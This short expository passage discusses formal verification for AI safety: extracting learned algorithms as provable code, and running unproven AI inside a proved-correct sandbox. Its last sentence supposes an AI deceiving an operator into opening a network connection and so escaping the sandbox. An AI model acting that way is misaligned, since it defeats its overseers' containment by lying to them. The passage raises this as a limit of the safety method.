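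Another difficulty is that nobody can state, let alone prove, that a large neural network always behaves well. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using learned networks to discover algorithms, then extracting those algorithms as ordinary code, which people can prove things about. GPT-6 Astra's proved additions to CompCert are a modest example of ordinary code replacing a model. Nobody has extracted such an algorithm for tasks like conversation.

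An AI that can't be proved safe could still run inside a sandbox that has been proved correct. The theorem might guarantee that the AI never writes outside its own memory or opens a network connection, but it would not cover the AI deceiving an operator into opening one.
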